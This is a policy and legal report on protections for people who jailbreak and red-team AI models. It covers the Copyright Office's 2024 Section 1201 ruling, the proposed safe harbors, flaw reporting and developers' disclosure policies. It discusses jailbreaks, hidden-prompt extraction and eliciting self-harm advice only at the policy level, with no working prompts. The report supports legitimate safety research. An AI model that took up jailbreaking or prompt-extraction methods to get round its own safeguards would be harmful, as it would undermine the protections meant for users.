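It was also unclear which copyrighted work, if any, a jailbreak gives access to. No court or agency had settled whether copyright protects AI models, and a chatbot's users may interact only with a program that relays messages, not with the model itself. The disc licensors argued that getting past a safeguard gives a user no more access to the underlying software than before. Their argument is convincing for the hypothetical self-harm study, because the model would compose the advice in response to the prompt, so the safeguard was not blocking access to an existing text.

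### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA supported the exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but thought that some jailbreaks violate Section 1201, such as a prompt that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. Those instructions may be under copyright because somebody wrote them, and the developer has trained the model not to disclose them. NTIA believed that a researcher who extracted them with a jailbreak would be circumventing an access control.

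Extracting a model's hidden instructions is a better example of possible circumvention than eliciting harmful advice, because the instructions are a particular work that the developer is trying to keep secret. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreaking "as described in the record" was unlikely to be circumvention. She could have added that, under the statute, a measure controls access when someone with the right information can get through it, and ordinary users have no authorized way to see the hidden instructions. A court might decide either way whether a measure with no authorized way through it controls access. The 2024 ruling therefore gives less assurance to researchers who try to extract hidden instructions than to those who measure harmful answers.

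The table compares the two agencies' views.

| Conduct | Register of Copyrights | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing from a valid account in breach of the terms | Not circumvention | Not circumvention |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Not circumvention | Not circumvention |
| Getting around a rate limit | Probably not circumvention | Probably not circumvention |
| Jailbreaking to get harmful answers | Probably not circumvention | Sometimes, if the safeguard protects access to a program |
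| Jailbreaking to get hidden instructions | Probably not, on the evidence presented | Circumvention, if copyright protects them |
| Hacking into a login system | Could be circumvention | Could be circumvention |

NTIA responded to the argument that contracts were the real problem by noting that breaking the terms of service may carry a much lower penalty than violating Section 1201. A researcher who would risk a contract claim might therefore still be deterred by the copyright claim. The Register had accepted similar reasoning about security research in 2021. But that reasoning only works if Section 1201 applies to the research, or if researchers reasonably fear that it does, and Perlmutter saw no objective basis for that fear.

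As an alternative, NTIA suggested reading the existing security exemption to include some AI research, reasoning that a biased or harmful output might itself be a security flaw. Perlmutter declined, saying that nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and that the evidence might not have supported doing so. Expanding it would also have helped little, because the exemption still required a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission.

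### The problem of the closed service

Perlmutter found, partly from the supporters' own evidence, that the real obstacle was developers' control over their services. The supporters had complained that companies may refuse to sell researchers more usage or stop showing some of a model's outputs, both of which companies can do without relying on copyright law. They had also cited a warning by Longpre and colleagues that legal protection alone doesn't prevent suspensions.

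She was right about that, because an exemption would not have restored Southen's accounts or let the researchers who tested Baidu's chatbot Ernie send it more prompts. But researchers can face two obstacles at once, and removing the legal one would still have been some help to those who had kept their accounts.

Perlmutter also worried that an exemption for good-faith AI research might lead people to infer that all other jailbreaking violates Section 1201, when it probably doesn't. A company that jailbreaks a chatbot to compare products, or a user who does it out of curiosity, might then seem to face more legal risk than before.

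### A partial win or a defeat?

Reports at the time treated the Copyright Office's refusal to grant researchers the protection they had requested as a defeat. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) and IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) both led with the denial.

The Hacking Policy Council saw the outcome differently. Writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra said that people who red-team AI had "cause to celebrate", because the Office had stated that their common methods alone don't violate Section 1201. They argued that researchers may now have grounds to call a company's threat to sue under that law bogus. Geiger had represented the Council before the Office, so he had reason to present the outcome as a success. But the Council had asked for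 this statement in advance, so he and Chopra weren't just making a loss look better.

In some ways the reasoning helps researchers more than the exemption would have. An exemption lasts three years and protects only people who meet its conditions. If Section 1201 doesn't apply to jailbreaks, nobody needs an exemption from it or has to prove good faith. The reasoning may also help people who build testing tools. Section 1201 separately restricts supplying the means of circumvention, and NTIA complained that this can prevent people who have an exemption from getting the help they need to use it. That restriction shouldn't apply to a tool that doesn't circumvent anything.

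However, Perlmutter's reasoning is only advice to the Librarian, whereas an exemption is a regulation, and judges can read the statute for themselves. She hedged nearly every finding with phrases such as "on this record", and she called parts of that record thin. The decisions she cited on accounts and network blocks came from trial courts, and by her own account only "most" of them agreed about valid passwords. A single appeals court ruling that read "bypass" more broadly could undo much of her 2024 interpretation.

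The reading also covers only online services. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a talking toy tells children, and the toy runs a small model behind encryption. Breaking the encryption is the kind of act Section 1201 was written to forbid. The security exemption might not help if the researcher is looking for cruel or biased remarks rather than a security flaw. Geiger and Chopra warn that breaking encryption for this kind of AI research is probably still illegal. This gap is likely to matter more as more companies build AI into their devices.

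The ruling also does not protect a researcher from an account ban, a contract claim or liability under the CFAA. It removes some of the fear of Section 1201, which was probably less likely than any of these to be used against an ordinary chatbot study. Perlmutter found no sign that any AI service had relied on Section 1201 to deter such research.

### The 2027 cycle

The process has begun again, on the timetable set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the Office published a notice that sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit their evidence. Opponents must respond by February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22.

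The Office plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and will go through the full process. Security researchers can therefore expect to keep their exemption until October 2030, with the same limits.

The Office's timetable identifies only two of the subjects in the ten classes, the medical device exemption and the repair of equipment that runs on software. It doesn't indicate whether anyone has petitioned again for AI research. If someone has, supporters will need better evidence than they had in 2024. The most useful evidence would be an example of a researcher who dropped a specific project because of Section 1201, or a letter in which a developer threatened to sue under it. Research on locked devices would also make a stronger case than research on chatbots, because the devices actually have locks to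 bypass.

A petition about chatbots would also have to address Perlmutter's concerns about access without permission. NTIA's version of the exemption had dropped the permission requirement, and she said she would have "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on servers they have no right to use. She mentioned the risk of abuse and said the cost of answering large numbers of prompts might make companies less willing to offer free or cheap services.

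If none of the ten classes covers AI research, it is too late to add one, because the deadline for petitions passed in August. Supporters would have to wait for the next cycle, whose exemptions would take effect in 2030, or persuade Congress to act sooner, which Perlmutter suggested in 2024.

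## What did the 2024 safe harbor proposal ask for?

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to voluntarily promise researchers a legal safe harbor, which would protect them from legal action, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect them from losing their accounts. Neither promise depended on Congress or the courts. The exemption from Section 1201, which the Copyright Office rejected seven months later, would still have left developers free to sue researchers on other grounds or close their accounts.

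### The open letter

The paper's 23 authors, most of them at American universities such as MIT, Princeton and Stanford, released an open letter alongside it on March 5. More than 300 people, including academics, journalists, legal professionals and people in creative fields, had signed the letter when ETCentric published *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. By June the total had passed 350, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a policy memo by three of the paper's authors. The signatures show wide support among people who do this research or rely on it, but they don't show that companies would agree.

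The letter made two requests, quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The first was a legal safe harbor to "indemnify" good-faith research that follows established disclosure rules. The second was that companies let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, which would protect research that follows the rules from suspensions and ease the concern that companies choose their own evaluators.

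"Indemnify" was a poor choice of word because it usually means covering someone's losses and legal costs, and nothing in the paper's model wording commits a company to paying a researcher's lawyer. The abstract of the March paper also used the word, but the abstract of the version that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) published at a machine learning conference that July uses "protecting" instead.

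Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues argue in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that voluntary promises are worth asking for because they could lead to deeper change, as companies would get practice in turning reports of harm into fixes.

### Where the idea came from

For years, software companies have promised not to sue security researchers who follow their vulnerability disclosure policies. US civilian agencies now have to adopt such policies. *FLARE-AI* traces coordinated disclosure back about three decades and cites research showing that it greatly speeds up the release of fixes. According to Longpre's October 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Google pays more than $12 million a year for reports of flaws.

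Some AI companies had adopted safe harbors too, but these mostly covered research on traditional security flaws. So a researcher who found a way into other people's accounts could have had more protection than one who found a chatbot giving teenagers dangerous advice.

The closest model for the 2024 proposal came from social media. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to make an exception in its terms for journalists and researchers who collect data automatically or set up research accounts. Facebook considered the idea for months and then refused, saying it couldn't distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of these tools. In January 2022 the institute published *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, which proposed a law instead.

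Its draft bill would have barred civil claims and criminal liability for collecting certain information from a platform, including public posts, advertisements, and anything else the Federal Trade Commission decided researchers could collect without unduly burdening users' privacy. To qualify, a project had to aim to inform the public about matters of public concern, and researchers had to protect users' privacy, keep the data away from government agencies, and avoid materially burdening the platform. Three senators put the text, with minor changes, into a draft of their Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

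The bill protected any research project that met its conditions, whatever the researcher's profession. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that people without credentials do a lot of useful research, and that "journalist" is hard to define. If a platform sued, the researcher would have to show a court that the project met the conditions. Longpre and colleagues adopted this approach for their legal safe harbor.

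The Knight bill let platforms keep their technical barriers and build new ones. It gave researchers a defense in court but no right to an account. That matters more for chatbots than for public posts, because evaluators usually can't test a closed chatbot without an account. The bill also defined a platform as a service where users interact publicly with each other, which doesn't describe a chatbot. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to extend the senators' version to generative AI.

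### The legal promises

The paper includes model wording that a company could copy into its own policy. In it, the company promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone whose good-faith research follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. Ruling out threats matters because a lawyer's letter can end a study without a lawsuit. The company then makes four more specific promises.

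The proposal asked developers to promise not to bring claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around technical protections. This promise seemed less valuable after October 2024 than it had in March, because the Register of Copyrights concluded that month that jailbreaking a chatbot probably doesn't violate Section 1201 of the Act. It could still help if a court disagreed.

The company also agrees to treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. This is probably the most useful of the four promises, because the CFAA depends on authorization and the company grants it. A researcher who jailbreaks a model would no longer have to guess whether a court would call that exceeding authorized access. But the drafting seems to contain a mistake. The promise covers "your security research", although the safe harbor is supposed to cover research on any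 behavior that the usage policy forbids. A company that adopts the wording should delete "security", or a study of self-harm advice might fall outside the promise.

The proposal also asks the company to waive any terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research. For the self-harm study, this would lift OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic's bans on jailbreaks and on soliciting methods of self-harm. It would presumably also excuse an adult who registers as a 15-year-old to test the protections for teenagers.

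Finally, if someone else takes legal action against the researcher, such as a person whose private data the model revealed, the company will take steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The company doesn't promise to defend the researcher, but its statement would be useful evidence.

### Who decides what good faith is

In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider giving up this power the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

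If a company is the only judge of good faith, it can read the results before it decides. It could excuse a flattering study and find bad faith in an embarrassing one, so researchers could not predict the decision when planning their work. The proposal would instead let researchers justify their conduct in court, against rules the company had published beforehand.

Going to court is slow and expensive, as X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows, but most disputes would probably never get that far. A company is less likely to threaten someone who followed its published rules if it would have to persuade a judge that they acted in bad faith.

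The company would still write the rules, so it could declare its most popular chatbot out of scope or require approval before publication. To limit this, the proposal defines the scope to include any behavior that the usage policy forbids. But researchers would also have to leave out-of-scope systems alone, and the list of their duties begins with the words "include, but are not limited to". A company that wanted to offer a safe harbor in name only could use that wording to add duties of its own.

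### Keeping the account open

Under the technical safe harbor, the company commits only to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It also promises not to limit research because the research is against its interests, to provide independent and timely review of research proposals, to offer an appeals process for restricted accounts, and to reinstate accounts it has penalized for good-faith research.

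Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to carry this out. In the first, a trusted outside body, such as a university or a nonprofit, approves researchers before they start. The company gives API keys to that body, which decides who may use them and takes responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to social media data. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government pilot program through which AI companies already provide credits to researchers.

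The other way is for the company to review suspensions after they happen. It publishes its criteria, gives reasons for its decisions and hears appeals, ideally with an independent reviewer. Companies give up less control this way, and it is the proposal's alternative for those that won't share decisions about access.

An appendix combines the two. A researcher registers the project in advance, listing the account, affiliation, investigators, timeline and any sensitive topics that would break the usage policy. Nobody has to approve it at that stage. If the company's systems later flag the account, staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if there isn't one. If there is, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the violations match the registered plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. A company that still has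 concerns can suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, with a suggested time limit of about 30 days.

This procedure is sensible for a university laboratory, but it would have done little for Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned. He had no recognized institution or supervisor, so Midjourney could have suspended him under the proposal's criteria. The legal safe harbor covers "anyone", as the Knight bill did, but this version of the technical safe harbor reintroduces credentials.

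Registration also lets the developer identify an evaluator's account and could lead it to give that account more careful answers than other customers get. Consumer Reports uses anonymous shoppers, but a registered researcher gives up that anonymity. To address this, the university could hold the registration and release it only if the developer flags the account.

### What researchers promise in return

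Researchers have duties under both safe harbors, most of them borrowed from security research. They may test only systems that are in scope. They must not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. If a model reveals someone else's data, they must stop testing, report the problem immediately and delete every copy.

Researchers must also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If releasing the details would be illegal, they must keep them confidential permanently.

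The 90-day delay makes sense for a jailbreak, which other people could copy before the developer has fixed it. It makes less sense for a failure rate. A report that 7 percent of a chatbot's answers to unhappy teenagers contain harmful advice would warn parents and give an attacker almost no help. The suggested wording restricts "vulnerability details", so the researcher could reasonably publish the 7 percent figure at once and hold back the prompts that produced the worst answers. But a company might read the rule more strictly and expect the researcher to wait 90 days, by which time the model might have changed.

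### Why researchers need both promises

Longpre and colleagues note that a legal promise doesn't stop a company from closing an account or slowing it down. With only a promise about accounts, the company could still threaten to sue. The table applies each promise separately to the self-harm study.

| Event | Legal safe harbor only | Technical safe harbor only |
|---|---|---|
| The university's lawyers review the plan | They can approve it, because the company has waived the terms | They may block it, because it still breaks the terms |
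| Filters flag the account after 600 prompts | The company can close the account and end the study | The company checks the registration or hears an appeal |
| The published failure rate embarrasses the company | It can't sue, but it can close the account | It has to leave the account open, but it can threaten to sue |
| The researcher plans a follow-up study | There may be no account to use | There is an account, but the legal risk remains |

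Stanford HAI notes that some research organizations conduct legal or institutional reviews and might reject a project that breaks the terms of service. A university could therefore stop a study before the developer had heard of it.

Even with both promises, a suspension would do some damage, because the developer might update the model before the researcher wins an appeal. The remaining 1,400 prompts would then be a separate, smaller study of a different model. The developer could avoid this by checking the registration before suspending the account, so review before a suspension helps researchers much more than reinstatement afterwards.

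### Objections

Facebook refused the Knight proposal because a company can't easily tell a researcher from someone pretending to be one, and AI companies face the same problem. To address this, the 2024 proposal bases protection on conduct, which a company or court can examine afterwards. Someone who gets a weapon recipe from a model and never reports the flaw would break the rules and lose protection.

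That answer works well for the legal safe harbor, because a lawsuit always comes afterwards. It works less well for the technical one, because a dangerous answer does harm as soon as the wrong person reads it. But the company promises only not to penalize the account. The template wording doesn't require it to switch off its filters or make the model answer. A malicious user who registered a false project would gain some extra time before a suspension, but would have to give the company a name, an affiliation and a research plan to check. Most would probably prefer to open another anonymous account.

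Review also takes staff time, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies already have a backlog of research applications. They want universities and nonprofits to share the work in return for wider access. Having researchers register beforehand would also reduce the work. For example, if a company closed 100,000 accounts a month and 1% of the owners said they were doing research, checking those 1,000 claims at half an hour each would take 500 hours. If only 50 of those owners had registered, the company could check only their claims, which would take 25 hours.

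Another worry is that more testing will turn up more dangerous information. Klyman and colleagues respond that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This goes too far, since a hostile government might find a jailbreak without help, but a teenager with a grudge might only be able to use one that somebody else has published. The disclosure rules are a better reply, because they give the developer time to fix the flaw and keep the most dangerous details private. They work less well if the developer can't fix the flaw in 90 days, or if the same jailbreak works on other companies' models and nobody has told those companies.

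Companies will also worry about rivals who copy a model and call it research. The proposal concedes that the more people have access, the harder it is to make sure they all follow the rules. The waiver helps a little because it covers only research on the model, so a company that used the model's answers to train a competing product would still be breaking the terms. Studies of copying itself are harder to handle because they look the same as theft until the researcher reports the result. Companies already tolerate some of this work. *FLARE-AI* notes, for example, that Google's bug bounty program covers attacks that extract a model's weights.

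The most serious objection to advance approval is that elite universities could become the new gatekeepers. If companies choose a few famous partners, researchers elsewhere would be no better off than they are under the companies' own programs. The proposal acknowledges this and calls for NAIRR to help choose a wider group, including international universities and organizations such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, which works on African languages. But NAIRR is an American program, and Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators. An appeals process open to anyone would be fairer, although it would also attract more false claims.

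Klyman and colleagues observe that laboratories with direct links to AI companies do much of the published research on those companies' models. In the October talk, Longpre said that some less established researchers fear that testing a company's models will hurt their chances of getting a job there. A safe harbor can do little about this, because a company never has to explain why it didn't hire someone.

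### What a company can't promise

A company can agree not to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. If the company states that it authorized the research, though, a CFAA charge should be harder to prove.

Some outputs are illegal whether or not the company permits them. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some places, even for testing, and that the risk is greatest with image and video generators. The clearest example is sexual imagery of children. An outsider can't safely test an image generator's safeguards by trying to produce such imagery, and even keeping the evidence may be illegal. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, protect the people who carry them out. They think this may require a statute, though a policy statement like the Justice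 Department's could also help.

The proposal is also designed around US law. Other countries have different rules, and a company could vary its policy by the user's location. The proposal acknowledges that the balance between wider testing and possible misuse needs more empirical study. Companies could help by trying a safe harbor for a year and publishing how many people registered, how many accounts the filters flagged, and how many claims of research turned out to be false.

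Because the promises are voluntary, companies can also decline to make them. Klyman and colleagues reported in June 2024 that several had said they wouldn't change their policies until the government required it. By February 2025, six of the authors were recommending in a Stanford HAI policy brief that policymakers require safe harbors if companies don't adopt them.

### From permission to reporting

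The 2024 paper covered relatively little about what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Longpre and a larger group addressed this in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes a proposal by more than 30 researchers for companies to let outsiders probe their models and give them a way to disclose flaws publicly. Longpre called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West", with some people posting their jailbreaks on social media.

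According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the group recommended three things: a standard report form with guidelines for good-faith research, developer-run disclosure programs that cover much more than security flaws, and a shared system to pass reports to everyone affected.

Sharing flaw reports is more important for AI than for most software, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that a flaw can concern the companies that supply a model's data or build products on it. If an image generator readily produces sexual images of children, the suppliers of its training data should check whether they have distributed real ones. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a coordination center where organizations would subscribe to reports by tag. For instance, Meta might follow reports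 tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency might follow those about cybersecurity.

Longpre and others then built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI. For the accompanying paper of the same name, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 fields, and few gave guidance on material that is illegal to possess. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. This is a problem for uninvited evaluators, because anyone who reports a jailbreak under their own name also tells the developer that they broke its terms.

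The tool accepts any kind of flaw, so the self-harm study would qualify even though it found no security hole. The researcher first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the researcher to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Otherwise it requires only six fields and produces a single report that the researcher can download or send to several organizations. It doesn't store reports centrally by default, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of unfixed flaws.

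Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released their tool for reporting AI flaws on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organizations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The tool makes reporting easier but can't protect the person who reports. They still describe safe harbors as essential.

Others have since come to similar conclusions. HackerOne extended its safe harbor for security research to AI in January 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026). That August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers still lacked "a safe and reliable way" to tell companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

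The contracts that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggested in September 2026 could include a narrower version of the legal safe harbor and settle in advance what to do if a court or agency demands sensitive information. With these terms, evaluators would have less reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit. This safe harbor is easier for a company to accept because the company already knows who is testing and what they plan to do. But it protects only evaluators who have an agreement with the developer, and the university researcher in the self-harm study doesn't have one.

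## How have developers responded?

Since 2024, developers have mostly responded by paying for reports of more kinds of flaws and inviting more outsiders to look for them, but they have done less for people who test without an invitation. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to some research on how its models behave. Anthropic's public safe harbor, in rules dated May 2026, still covers only security research. Neither company promises in its disclosure policy to keep a tester's account open.

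### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the seven had a legal safe harbor that clearly covered good-faith research on every kind of flaw. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue security researchers but kept the final say on who was acting in good faith. Meta's promise for Llama 2 seemed to cover only privacy and security problems, such as getting the model to leak its training data. Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor at all. The paper's text lists Google among the companies with safe harbors, but its table marks Google as having none.

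Cohere, a Canadian developer, made no legal promise, but its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks. Testers had to report any forbidden output immediately and use it only to document their results responsibly. That permission may be more useful to an evaluator than a safe harbor limited to security, because someone who follows it hasn't broken the contract, and the company therefore has less reason to sue or close the account.

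The comparison also covered account enforcement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much about how they caught violations, and only Google and Inflection gave users some explanation when they blocked a prompt. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at just three companies: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney's inclusion calls for caution, because the same paper cites its suspension of the artist Reid Southen as an example of suspension without a chance to appeal.

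### What had changed by February 2025

OpenAI was the first to respond. In late January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, it added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues thought this came closer to a full legal safe harbor than anything the other six developers offered, though they couldn't tell exactly which activities it protected. The word "academic" is one source of doubt, because it fits the university researcher in the self-harm study, but a journalist who sent the same 2,000 prompts would have a much weaker claim to protection.

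After the 2024 paper came out, Anthropic started a model safety bounty that offered rewards for new "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions, in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A February 2025 Stanford HAI brief listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere as exceptions to a general pattern of protecting only security research, but found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. This finding isn't an independent check on the 2024 paper, because all six people who wrote the brief had worked on that paper and relied on the same review of seven companies, with a few updates.

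In July 2023, many leading developers pledged at the White House to "incent" outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI judged in February 2025 that they had kept this promise unevenly. The pledge's wording made uneven compliance easy, because a company can reward reports through a bounty without giving up its right to sue anyone or close an account.

Outsiders have since begun grading developers on their safe harbors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers 13 companies, has an indicator for whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. Because the indicator measures only disclosure, a developer could satisfy it by publishing a policy that protects hardly anyone.

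### Anthropic's promise to security researchers

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in the company's websites and apps, such as a badly configured server. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of the models' answers. The rules for Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne (version of May 7, 2026) similarly exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

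In both documents, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research if the researcher, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It generally presumes good faith when people follow its rules, which helps somewhat, but it still makes the final decision, an arrangement that Longpre and colleagues objected to in 2024.

Researchers must also comply with all applicable laws. This condition weakens Anthropic's promise where researchers need it, because someone who doesn't know whether a test violates the CFAA can't know whether they meet the condition. Anthropic may change the policy at any time, but flaws reported before a change stay under the old version, so it can't easily withdraw the promise after reading an embarrassing report.

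Anthropic could not protect the self-harm study just by deleting the exclusion. Its rules also require testers to do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists, and forbid them to "download, or otherwise retain" the data they collect. These limits make sense for someone who has found a way into a customer database, but a researcher measuring a failure rate has to keep all 2,000 answers and continue testing long after the first harmful one.

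Anthropic invites anyone who encounters a jailbreak to report it by email, with enough detail to reproduce it. This invitation is weak evidence of permission to look for jailbreaks, because the usage policy requires "prior authorization" for jailbreaking, and "encounter" suggests that the person came across the problem by chance. Anthropic would probably welcome most reports from people who searched without authorization, but those people have no written promise to rely on.

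Anthropic's bounty rules also bar researchers from revealing even the existence of a vulnerability until the company confirms in writing that they can. Anthropic nonetheless says that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. The rules set no deadline for the confirmation, though they refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. Under the 2024 proposal, the wait would usually end after 90 days.

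The bounty requires testers to open their accounts with an email address that HackerOne supplies and to add their HackerOne name to every request their software sends. This lets Anthropic tell registered security testers from unknown attackers while a test is running. A technical safe harbor could label safety evaluations in the same way, and Anthropic could check for the label before suspending anyone. Testers would lose their anonymity, as they would by registering under the 2024 proposal.

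### OpenAI's broader but less certain promise

OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025) makes no promise about legal action. It refers researchers to the rules of the company's bounty program, which OpenAI runs on Bugcrowd. Stanford HAI found in February 2025 that OpenAI's safe harbor covered "model issues research" and, in limited cases, "academic research related to model safety".

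OpenAI's safe harbor is worded more broadly than Anthropic's, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid "unsolicited safety testing". If the safe harbor still covers academic safety research, OpenAI has promised not to sue over work that its contract prohibits, though it could still close the researcher's account. A cautious university lawyer would probably ask OpenAI which document prevails before approving a study.

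OpenAI's terms on publication depend on the kind of flaw. For security vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) asks people not to share the details while it works on a fix, after which it will agree on a timeline with them. The policy sets no limit on how long the fix may take. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behavior, and tells people to report them through other channels. The request therefore does not apply to an uninvited evaluator who publishes a failure rate, but the policy does not protect that evaluator either.

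### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google and Meta had bounties and legal protection for security research when Stanford HAI wrote its brief. Neither company protected broader safety research, and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In October 2025 Google opened a separate bounty for flaws in its AI products, but excluded jailbreaks and asked users to report harmful content through the products themselves.

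Microsoft was not among the seven developers in the 2024 comparison, but its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to take civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. GitHub also promises not to notify law enforcement and exempts researchers from some of its site rules. Other companies could copy these useful terms, but they protect only security research under GitHub's program and don't commit Microsoft as a whole.

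Microsoft also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it formed with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues quote the group's aim to "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". This is a research goal and gives evaluators no legal commitment to cite in court.

The 2024 comparison also left out xAI, whose January 2025 acceptable use policy prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or otherwise had the company's permission. Uninvited testers are in much the same position at Anthropic, which also requires permission for jailbreaking.

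The table compares what developers offer with what Longpre and colleagues requested. The column for Google and Meta is based on the 2024 paper and the 2025 brief, and either company may have changed its terms since.

| Request in 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | Yes, as of 2025 | Yes, for security research | Yes, for security research |
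| Research beyond security | Partly covered, as of 2025 | Outside the public safe harbor | Not covered |
| Account protection | No promise in its disclosure policy | No promise in its disclosure policy | Not part of the comparison |
| Independent judge of good faith | None named in its disclosure policy | No; Anthropic decides | Meta decides for itself |
| Appeal | Offered, without a deadline | Offered to consumers, without a deadline | None found in 2024 |
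| Freedom to publish | Asks for a delay until it has a fix | Requires written confirmation first | Not part of the comparison |

### HackerOne's standard promise

In January, HackerOne (2026) released the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt to protect AI researchers instead of drafting their own policy. It had offered a similar statement for security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, since 2022.

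A company that adopts the AI statement agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. These promises closely follow the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, lists work by Longpre, Klyman and their colleagues among the recommendations it follows.

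The statement covers much more than security. HackerOne's examples include probing a model's behavior, unintended outputs, ways around safeguards, and tests of how reliably a system works under unusual conditions. The self-harm study would fit the second of these. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

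A company adopts the statement by changing one setting in its program. The program then displays a badge, and the company can remove the protection only through HackerOne's staff. HackerOne describes a safe harbor statement as a binding commitment. As with the 2024 wording, publicly authorizing the research should make a CFAA claim hard to sustain.

HackerOne also says that companies shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and that they may not remove the promised protection afterward because they disagree with the researcher. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to common best practices. However, HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, and best practices are much less established for testing chatbots than for testing websites.

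A bigger gap is that adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the badge and leave out its main chatbot. The statement also applies only to systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne's list of commitments doesn't include keeping accounts open. An exemption from the terms would remove one reason for suspending an account, but Anthropic, for example, can end some consumer subscriptions even if the user hasn't broken the terms.

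HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any AI developer that had adopted the statement. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty rules from May 7, 2026, the field for the AI safe harbor is blank. That is weaker evidence than a refusal, but the rules also put jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope, which makes adoption at that time unlikely. OpenAI runs its bounty on Bugcrowd, so it can't adopt the statement through a HackerOne setting, but it could make the same promises in its own policy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication.

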